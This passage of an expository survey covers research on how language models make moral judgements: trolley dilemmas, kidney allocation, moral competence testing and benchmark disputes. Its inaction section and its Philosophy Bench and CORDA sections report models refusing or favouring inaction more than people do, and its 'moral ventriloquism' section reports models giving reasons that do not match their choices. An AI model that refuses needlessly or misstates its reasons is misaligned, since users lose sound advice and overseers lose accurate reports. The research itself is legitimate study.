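A model can show a stronger preference in this sense without giving the feature more weight. The survey's visitors scored 0.49 for sparing the young, partly because that figure averages over people who disagree. A model that had learned only that most people spare the young, and always chose to spare them, would score 1.

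PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving smaller groups. When Takemoto asked it to explain some of these choices, it often replied, wrongly, that fewer people would die. The model may have misread the numbers. If so, these choices aren't evidence of an unusual moral view.

In a later comparison of 52 models, the commercial models and the open models with more than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the program) were relatively close to human preferences.

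Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers depend on how a question presents the options. Even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can change the answer. If the first option always describes the car staying on course, a model that tends to pick the first option will seem to prefer staying on course. Oh and Demberg conclude that previous claims about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld. Takemoto's exact figures are therefore unreliable, although a tendency to pick one label would not by itself make a model favour humans over pets if humans appeared equally often under each label.

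### Trolley cases and other standard dilemmas

In *A moral Turing test*, 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5 judged dilemmas from Greene's research. The models' judgments differed between personal and impersonal dilemmas in the same way as people's. Greene attributes this difference in people to an emotional response to personal harm, but a model could have learned it from human writing, including articles about these dilemmas, so the pattern is weak evidence of the process that produced it.

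*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared the answers of newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with people's votes on 100 dilemmas. The models agreed with people's quick, intuitive votes in 62% to 88% of cases, and with their more considered votes about as often. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with one another. If two people typically agreed on 75 of the 100 dilemmas, a model that agreed with people on 77 would be doing as well as anyone could expect.

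### Inaction and the answer "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, looked for such habits. They first gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative US sample of 285 people. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen of the dilemmas set costs and benefits against a moral rule, as in medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, as when people have to save water in a drought.

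In the first group, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Dolan reports that this happened whether or not the action would break a moral rule. Respect for rules can't explain this, because it gives no reason to avoid an action that breaks none. In terms of the CNI model, the difference from people looks more like a higher *I* than a higher *N*.

In the second group, the models were more altruistic than people, but mainly when helping others meant changing nothing. One question concerned a job that you hate but that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before.

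Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, found a bias towards answering "no". Suppose you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. You could ask a model either whether to leave the call and help or whether to stay on it. Answering "no" to both questions gives contradictory advice.

A tester can separate this habit from a preference for staying by asking both questions many times. Suppose a model answers "yes" to leaving 20% of the time and "yes" to staying 50% of the time. Because a "no" to staying is a recommendation to leave, it recommends leaving 20% of the time under the first wording and 50% under the second. The 30-point gap comes entirely from the wording, and the 35% average better measures how often the model favours leaving. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap averaged 4.6 points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the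 four models. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reported that GPT-4o was an exception to the "no" bias in the second experiment.

In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version further trained as a chatbot showed both biases. The version trained only to predict text showed neither, nor did Centaur, a version further trained on data from psychology experiments instead. Since all three started from the same model, this is good evidence that the chatbot training produced the biases in Llama. The comparison doesn't show which part of that training was responsible, or whether the same is true of other companies' models.

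One plausible explanation is that people who rate a chatbot's answers see one answer at a time. "No, don't leave the call" and "No, don't stay on the call" may each seem sensible, and a rater who sees only one of them can't notice the contradiction. Besides asking people which answers they like, Maier recommends using methods from psychology to test models for inconsistent answers.

*OMIT the Action* (2026) points out that this evidence about inaction rests on 13 pairs of stories and a few families of models. It also objects that the stories cover only the conflict between utilitarian and deontological ethics. The paper uses simulated advocates of five philosophies to sort new scenarios by the conflicts they raise.

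### Choosing who gets a kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on choices between two patients who need the same kidney. It took the cases and the human answers from earlier experiments.

In the first test, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Each model judged the same 14 pairs 60 times. Like most people, most models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. The models were less consistent about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even favoured patients with fewer of them.

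In the second test, 289 people and the models compared eight imaginary patients who were young or old, drank rarely or frequently, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. People generally cared most about age, but they might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank frequently and had a history of skin cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the one who drank less.

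In a points system, such fixation occurs when one feature is worth more than all the others together. Suppose a patient gets 5 points for being young, 3 for rarely drinking and 3 for having no other major illness. A young patient with neither of the other advantages has 5 points and loses to an old patient with both, who has 6. If youth were worth 7 points, a young patient would always beat an old one, because the other two features add up to only 6.

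Models also differed from people in harder cases, where people disagreed with each other. The models and nearly all the people chose a patient who was better off on every feature. When features conflicted, models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient would work afterwards, while people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity. A hospital might have good reasons to prefer either set of weights, so the disagreement alone doesn't show that the models were wrong.

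The third difference is that models rarely express indecision. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people often took it and models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference to most models. Hosseini suggests in Fetzer (2026), *Who gets the kidney?*, that people may flip a coin because they don't want to accept agency. If so, they are sometimes avoiding responsibility, and a machine need not copy that. But a coin flip can also be a fair way to choose between people with equal claims, and a model that never uses it gives one of them no chance.

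Models' answers were also more uniform than people's when they had to choose a patient. Across the 14 pairs in the first test, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing a model with a group of people, even though a single person might be just as consistent, because a hospital would consult the same model again and again. Suppose 60 of 100 doctors would choose one patient and 40 would choose the other. The second patient has a 40% chance of being chosen by a randomly selected doctor, but no chance with a model that always follows the majority.

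The usual way of scoring models encourages this. In the same example, a model that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a randomly selected doctor 60% of the time. A model that reproduces the doctors' disagreement, choosing the first patient 60% of the time and the second 40%, agrees only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A designer who wants a model to represent disagreement must therefore score it on the whole distribution of answers.

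Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices made by 132 people, then tested them on other choices by the same people. Qwen-3-14B did best, with its accuracy rising from 58% to 77%. When flipping a coin was a third option, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. The models learned to flip the coin, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

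### Reporting a friend

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites research in which models' stated moral positions differed from their decisions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) examines a related gap using a dilemma in which someone witnesses a crime. The crime ranges from minor to critical, and the culprit may be a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The researchers asked six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, three questions about each situation: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and "Do you report it?"

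The models answered on average that reporting the culprit was right in more than 90% of cases, and that they would do it themselves about as often. But they predicted that people would report the culprit only about half the time, and less often when the culprit was close to the witness. When the culprit in a burglary was the witness's best friend, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that loyalty would stop people from doing it.

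The first two answers are consistent with each other, since people often fail to do what is right. The third is harder to assess. A model has no best friend to be loyal to, just as a robot has no special tie to Janet's mother. It would be more worrying if a model gave equally little weight to loyalty when advising a man whose brother had committed the crime.

The study provides little evidence about how accurate the predictions were. Four people judged whether someone *should* report the crime in 80 of the situations, and the models' predictions differed from their judgements by 22.7 percentage points on average. But these judgements are a poor check on predictions of what people *would* do. The researchers also compared versions of OLMo, an open model, that had received different further training. The gap between "should" and "would" varied with the model's training and size, so training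 may contribute to it.

### When the dilemma is a picture

A robot or a self-driving car would have to judge a situation from camera images. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models that can process pictures. Each model judged a dilemma in three forms: a short text, the model's own caption of a picture, and the picture itself, which also contained the text. The researchers varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1.

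With text, Llama 3.2 chose to act about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. With pictures, it chose to act between 30% and 35% of the time whatever the ratio. LLaVA, an older research model, rarely chose to act with text and almost always did with pictures. Results with captions were close to those with text, so the extra detail in the scenes doesn't explain the change. The models could also copy out the words in the pictures almost perfectly, so poor image recognition doesn't explain it either. The larger of two Qwen models was more consistent than the smaller one.

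The models made less use of the numbers when they saw a picture. Yang and colleagues compare this to the dual-process account and suggest that pictures trigger something like intuition. The results don't establish that, because the effect could arise in many ways and the study did not test people on the same pictures.

The researchers also count it as a failure that models treated people from different social groups more equally when given pictures. That seems wrong, because most people in Bigman and Gray's studies rejected choosing victims by personal features when they could treat people equally instead. Ignoring a victim's profession or race usually isn't a fault, unlike losing track of how many people will die.

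### Differences between developers' models

Philosophy Bench, a 2026 test by Benedict Brady, gives models 100 everyday scenarios in which duty and good results conflict. In one, a doctor wants to bypass the protocol to enrol a child in a cancer study. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports large differences between companies' models. Anthropic's recent Claude models were the most deontological, and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of requests that would break a deontological principle. xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models and carried out many requests that others refused. OpenAI's GPT-5 models made the fewest outright mistakes, but they mostly avoided moral language and relied on what the user wanted.

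Brady also tested how far system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, could shift these tendencies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the most when instructed to favour duties or results. Across all the companies' models, instructions to favour duties had more effect than those to favour results. A business that builds a product on one of these models can therefore change the product's moral advice, perhaps without the customer knowing.

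The labels "deontological" and "consequentialist" can mislead here because the scenarios involve requests from users. A model that refuses out of caution will look deontological, just as a program that always answers "no" does in process dissociation. A model that follows every request will look consequentialist even if it never considers the results. The Decoder reports that Grok acted with little reflection on the moral questions, which is at least as consistent with obedience as with consequentialism.

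Three models, Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers by majority vote. If each grader were wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, it would be wrong 10% of the time. Models trained on similar text probably share some mistakes, and each grader also judged answers from its own company's models. Human grades for a sample of the answers would show how much these problems affect the results. The test compares models only with one another, so it can't show which is closest to people.

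### When a difference from people is a fault

Language models have learned from human writing much of what people consider relevant to a moral choice: how many will die, how old they are, whether the harm is direct, and how friendship affects what people do. They differ from people mainly in how they combine these considerations and in how much their answers depend on the form of the question.

The second kind of departure is easier to criticise because a tester can find it without knowing the right answer or what most people would say. If a model's advice changes when someone swaps "leave" for "stay", relabels the options or replaces a text with a picture of the same events, at least one of the answers is wrong or unsupported.

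A stronger preference for inaction needs more argument. Many moral theories hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and an adviser who knows little about someone's life has reason to be careful about recommending drastic changes. But those reasons don't apply equally to every action, since staying in a harmful situation can be riskier than leaving it. A model that favours inaction regardless of the risks is therefore flawed, even if most people have a milder form of the same tendency.

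Other departures from human judgment would be faults only if the human judgment were right. Visitors to the Moral Machine spared high-status characters more often, so a model that ignored status would be less like them but probably better. Models can also have biases of their own about personal features. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models over 50,400 trials and found that all nine had significant biases about protected attributes, which are features such as race and sex that the law often forbids people to discriminate by. The direction of the biases varied between models and situations. Such a bias is hard to defend in a model that allocates kidneys, whichever group it favours.

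The newest models covered here, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, already have successors, and most of the detailed comparisons with people used even older models. The figures may no longer hold, but a designer can repeat the tests on any new model. She would also need to examine the reasoning behind the model's verdicts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) argues that models can agree with people for different moral reasons, and *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) argues that models can make similar judgments to people while interpreting motives differently.

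## Testing whether a machine responds to moral reasons

A language model that rejects pushing the man in Footbridge may only be repeating a verdict that appears often in its training text. To judge how the model would handle a new case, a tester has to find out what its verdict depends on.

Moral performance means giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence means giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and several co-authors, including May, drew this distinction in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). They think competence would be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, for example if hospitals used it to allocate organs.

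Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about arithmetic in *Discerning What Matters*. Many people believe that division always makes a number smaller. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat this mistake, so it would not be competent at arithmetic.

Some definitions of moral competence require more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if competence also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models don't have it. The definition in *Nature* doesn't include these requirements, so a tester can study competence without first deciding whether a model cares about anyone.

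### Imitation, context and disagreement

Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties in testing moral competence. One, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, explains that models have in effect memorised the questions psychologists use, along with the published commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions, including some where the answer a model would expect people to want is wrong. Suppose a tester tells the Footbridge story but replaces the large man with a shop dummy filled with sand. A model that still objects to killing the man has matched the story to the familiar version and missed that he is now a dummy.

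Models can also give opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it is multiple choice or asks for a brief reply in the model's own words. Haas and colleagues recommend repeating each question in several wordings and formats, which would also expose the sensitivity to labels that Oh and Demberg found.

Another difficulty is that many considerations are relevant to a moral choice. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are hiding a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A tester can change one detail at a time and check which changes affect the answer. Suppose a model rates a lie acceptable 10% of the time when the lie hides an affair and 90% of the time when it hides a party. That difference is encouraging, but if moving the affair from Monday to Tuesday raises the rate from 10% to 40%, the model is also responding to something irrelevant. The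 tester needs to change both relevant and irrelevant details, because a model that rated every lie unacceptable would pass the day test but fail the party test.

She also has to decide which details are relevant, and she can't always tell from people's reactions. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists several things that change human verdicts, including the wording of the outcome and how close the people involved are to one another. Of these two, only a close relationship can create real obligations. It is safest to begin with details whose relevance hardly anyone disputes.

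Testing is also difficult because reasonable people disagree and moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest an international effort to develop separate evaluations for different cultures. A model that gives different answers in different countries might be adapting to local customs or to what each user wants to hear. A tester could distinguish these explanations by keeping the country the same and changing only the opinion the user seems to hold.

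### Whether a dilemma can be a benchmark

A benchmark is a set of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that researchers misunderstand moral dilemmas when they use them as benchmarks. Philosophers use dilemmas as thought experiments, changing the details until people's intuitions change and then asking what explains the difference. They can conclude that if someone has certain intuitions about Switch and Footbridge, a particular principle would explain them, but not that the intuitions are correct. Dilemmas are difficult by design and have no agreed right answer, so a benchmark has no answer to score a program's choice against.

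Researchers have often used public opinion instead. Scoring a program by its agreement with the Moral Machine survey measures how closely it matches the average respondent. LaCroix thinks it is a category mistake to treat this as a measure of how ethical the program is. Someone who believes there are no moral facts could reply that public opinion is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts this but says it is beside the point, because researchers often present facts about opinion as facts about ethics. A manufacturer could then call its car ethical based on a survey.

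The objection to using surveys seems right, but LaCroix goes too far in saying that dilemmas have no right or wrong answers. Almost everyone agrees that the surgeon in Transplant must not operate, and can explain why. Even where both options are defensible, some reasons for choosing one are plainly bad. A tester who doesn't know whether a program should turn the trolley still knows that the colour of the workman's hat should not affect its choice.

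A dilemma can also test whether a model follows the priorities it is given. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small models on 90 dilemmas, with and without an ordered list of rules. One list ranked avoiding direct physical harm to people above minimising the number of people harmed, so the right answer under that list is to refuse to push the man. In the scoring, each rule outweighs all the rules below it combined. With three rules, the weights could be 4, 2 and 1. A model that kept only the top rule would then score 4/7, or 57%, and one that broke only the top rule would score 3/7, or 43%.

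Without a list of priorities, nine of the ten models put avoiding direct harm before reducing total harm. However, a refusal to answer counted as a choice to do nothing, so a merely cautious model could look deontological. With a list, the models' average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, although several didn't consistently put humans before animals or animals before robots. Testing whether a model follows a list is useful to a developer who needs to control it, but it doesn't measure moral competence, because a model that followed every list perfectly would sacrifice people to save robots if the list put robots first.

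### Finding the relevant facts

Most tests give the model the morally relevant facts rather than requiring it to find them. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated language models on ethics. Of these, 66 used fixed cases, 52 compared the models' answers with a reference answer, and 28 checked whether the answers were consistent. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information and, by the survey's count, only one gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what mattered.

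Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see how much this matters. They asked lay people and six models to list the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. Other members of the public then chose the better of two responses on each point.

The first experiment used 590 judges and 12 cases from published research. No model did significantly worse than lay people at any of the five tasks, and four models did better at finding the relevant features. The second used 12 unpublished cases that contained irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. Its 586 judges rated three of the six models significantly worse than lay people at finding the relevant features, and none significantly better.

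Claude 3.7 Sonnet's log-odds scores for finding the relevant features were 0.14 in the first experiment and −0.35 in the second. At those scores, judges would be expected to prefer its list to a lay person's about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. That is a clear decline, but many judges still preferred the model's list.

The experiments can't show that irrelevant details caused the decline, because the second set of cases was also new. The models may have done well on the first set partly because they had seen those cases in training. The comparison also favoured people, since the researchers selected the best human response to each case but used each model's first response.

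*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports, more encouragingly, that irrelevant noise changed how many features eight models listed but had little effect on the content of the lists. This shows that the models were stable, but a model that overlooked the same crucial fact every time would also be stable.

### Irrelevant emotional context

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether an unrelated text or picture changes a model's answer to a moral question in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They collected 30 short texts and 30 pictures that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a description of a picnic or a foul smell, and placed them before moral questions. In the main test, the word "Later" linked the text to the question. That test included 687 easy questions, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of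 a hit-and-run driver.

Unpleasant texts made Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, less likely to choose the better action in the easy cases, by more than 30 percentage points on average. But pleasant and neutral texts also made its choices worse. Across all models, the largest average difference between unpleasant and neutral texts was only a little over a third of that drop, so much of the drop came from adding an unrelated text of any kind. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, often showed no significant effect.

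Shaw and colleagues compare these results with experiments in which people were more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Findings like these may not be reliable. For example, the evidence that disgust affects moral judgement largely disappeared in the later analysis that May and colleagues described. But a model that abandons an injured person because of a foul smell earlier in the day has a serious fault, whether or not people have the same fault.

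### Reasons that don't match choices

A tester could ask a model to explain its choice, but the explanation may not describe what produced the choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas. It used other language models to sort the responses into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stages involve avoiding punishment and pursuing self-interest, the middle ones meeting expectations and obeying rules, and the highest abstract principles such as universal rights.

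About 86% of the responses fell into the two highest stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. The models' reasons mostly matched their choices, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120B, tended to give high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and hypothesize that training has taught the models to sound morally mature without giving them the reasoning to match.

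The mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons more than choices. In one of his dilemmas, Heinz can't afford the drug that would save his wife and must decide whether to steal it. He could refuse because he fears prison or because he respects other people's rights, so his refusal doesn't reveal his stage. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that developers train models to give the kind of answer that Kohlberg ranked highest, and that the models doing the scoring had similar training.

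A more direct test would be to change the dilemma so that the model's stated reason no longer applies. If the model says it won't push the man because that would use him as a means, the tester can change the story so that his death is only a side effect. If the model still refuses but gives a different reason, the first reason may not have influenced its choice. One such result wouldn't be conclusive, since a choice can rest on two good reasons. A new reason after every change would be stronger evidence that the stated reasons don't influence the model's choice.

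### Looking inside a model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which of one model's artificial neurons were prominent as it processed 54 moral prompts. An automated system had described each neuron based on the texts that activate it most, and the researchers counted how many descriptions concerned ethics.

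About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics, whatever the type of prompt. But the highest-ranked ethical neuron was typically third in trolley cases, compared with ninth in other dilemmas and in role-playing prompts. Some prominent neurons instead had descriptions related to the setting, such as levers. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's vocabulary may determine which of the model's features are most prominent in its processing, so a morally irrelevant change of wording could change the verdict.

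They present this as a hypothesis, and their data don't show that it is true. The model recommended intervening in 19 of 31 trolley prompts, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite answer in 11. They kept only one response to each prompt, so some of this variation could be chance. A neuron may also respond to several unrelated things, and its description may miss some of them.

Like a brain scan, the study can't show that the activity caused the answer. To test that, researchers must change the activity and see whether the answer changes. Dasdan and colleagues cite research that has done this, including a study that found directions in models' internal activity corresponding to different moral concerns. Altering activity along those directions changed the models' outputs. Such experiments show that some internal features can influence moral answers, but a tester would still need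 to check whether those features respond to what matters in a case or only to moral vocabulary.

### The dispute over MoReBench

Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) present *MoReBench* as a test of how models reason through moral questions. It tests the considerations in a model's answer instead of its verdict. For each of its 1,000 dilemmas, a philosopher wrote a rubric that lists what a good answer should do. A typical rubric has between 10 and 30 criteria with different weights, and another language model decides whether the answer meets each one.

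Suppose a rubric for Janet's choice between her mother and the building project gives 3 points for considering her mother's loneliness, 2 for considering the people who need houses, and 1 for asking whether anyone else could visit. An answer that covers only the first two gets 5 of the 6 points, or 83%. On the real rubrics, models have scored about 60% to 75%.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores underestimate the models. A philosopher writing a rubric tries to list everything that matters, whereas a model answering a question has to organise a few considerations into useful advice. Janet, for example, would not be better off with a list of 30 points. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the human rubrics' content theirs included. The table shows five of the seven models they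 tested. Lazar also worked on the study by Kilov and colleagues, so the disagreement is not simply between optimists and sceptics.

| Model | Human rubric content in the model's rubric | Score for the model's ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

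Zhu and Lazar also compared rubrics from 11 models with the human ones, using 100 cases where the human rubrics seemed to contain the most points the models missed. Even in these cases, they counted 5,748 considerations that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in a human one. They found that 44% of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those rubrics to follow the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

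This is a convincing reply to the claim that the low scores show models don't know what matters, but it is less convincing as evidence of good moral reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing rubrics, but much worse at answering the questions. Either small models reason about as well as large ones, which their ordinary answers don't suggest, or writing a long list of considerations is fairly easy. To know whether 89% is high, we would also need to know how much of one philosopher's rubric a second philosopher would include.

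The count of missing considerations depended partly on GPT-5.4's classification of which points were unique to each side. This could have biased the count in favour of GPT-5.4's own rubrics, which scored best. Zhu and Lazar reduced this risk by counting only the points that a separate measure of textual similarity also identified as unique.

The reply also doesn't test whether a model uses its knowledge when it makes a choice. Llama 3.2 3B included 81% of the philosophers' content, but a model of the same name made much worse choices in easy cases after an unpleasant text. A model can evidently list the right considerations even though something irrelevant affects its choices. MoReBench's cases are already selected and written up as dilemmas, so a good rubric doesn't show whether a model would detect a moral problem buried in a long email.

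### Would people pass?

In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, professional philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the five tasks. Lay people judged the responses, so the philosophers may have made good points the judges didn't appreciate. Other research gives clearer reason to doubt that expertise makes moral judgement reliable.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers, other academics and members of the public pairs of moral cases in different orders. The cases concerned double effect, the difference between acting and failing to act, and moral luck. The order affected all three groups' judgments by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect.

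In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman used trolley cases and a choice between medical programmes described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. Order and wording again affected philosophers as much as other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think about different versions of the case didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it.

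So if moral competence required verdicts that never changed for irrelevant reasons, professional philosophers would lack it too. Haas and colleagues take the distinction between competence and performance from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from her use of it. A fluent speaker sometimes makes mistakes, but we have plenty of other evidence that she knows the language. We should make the same allowance for a model if it responds correctly to most relevant changes and makes only occasional mistakes.

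An order effect can also be partly a response to reasons. Someone who has just condemned the push in Footbridge may notice that Switch involves the same numbers of lives saved and lost, and become less confident about throwing the switch. That comparison is relevant to the case, unlike a change of label from "Case 1" to "(A)", though her verdict still shouldn't depend on the order of the questions.

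Human fallibility is a reason not to demand perfection from a machine, but a developer may still need to hold it to a higher standard than people. Philosophers who read the cases in different orders make different mistakes and can correct one another. If one model advises millions of people, the same fault can affect all of them. But the fault is easier to find in a model than in a philosopher, who will remember Footbridge if she has read it before Switch. A tester can ask the model about Switch in one conversation and about Footbridge followed by Switch in another, with nothing carried over between them, and repeat this hundreds of times.
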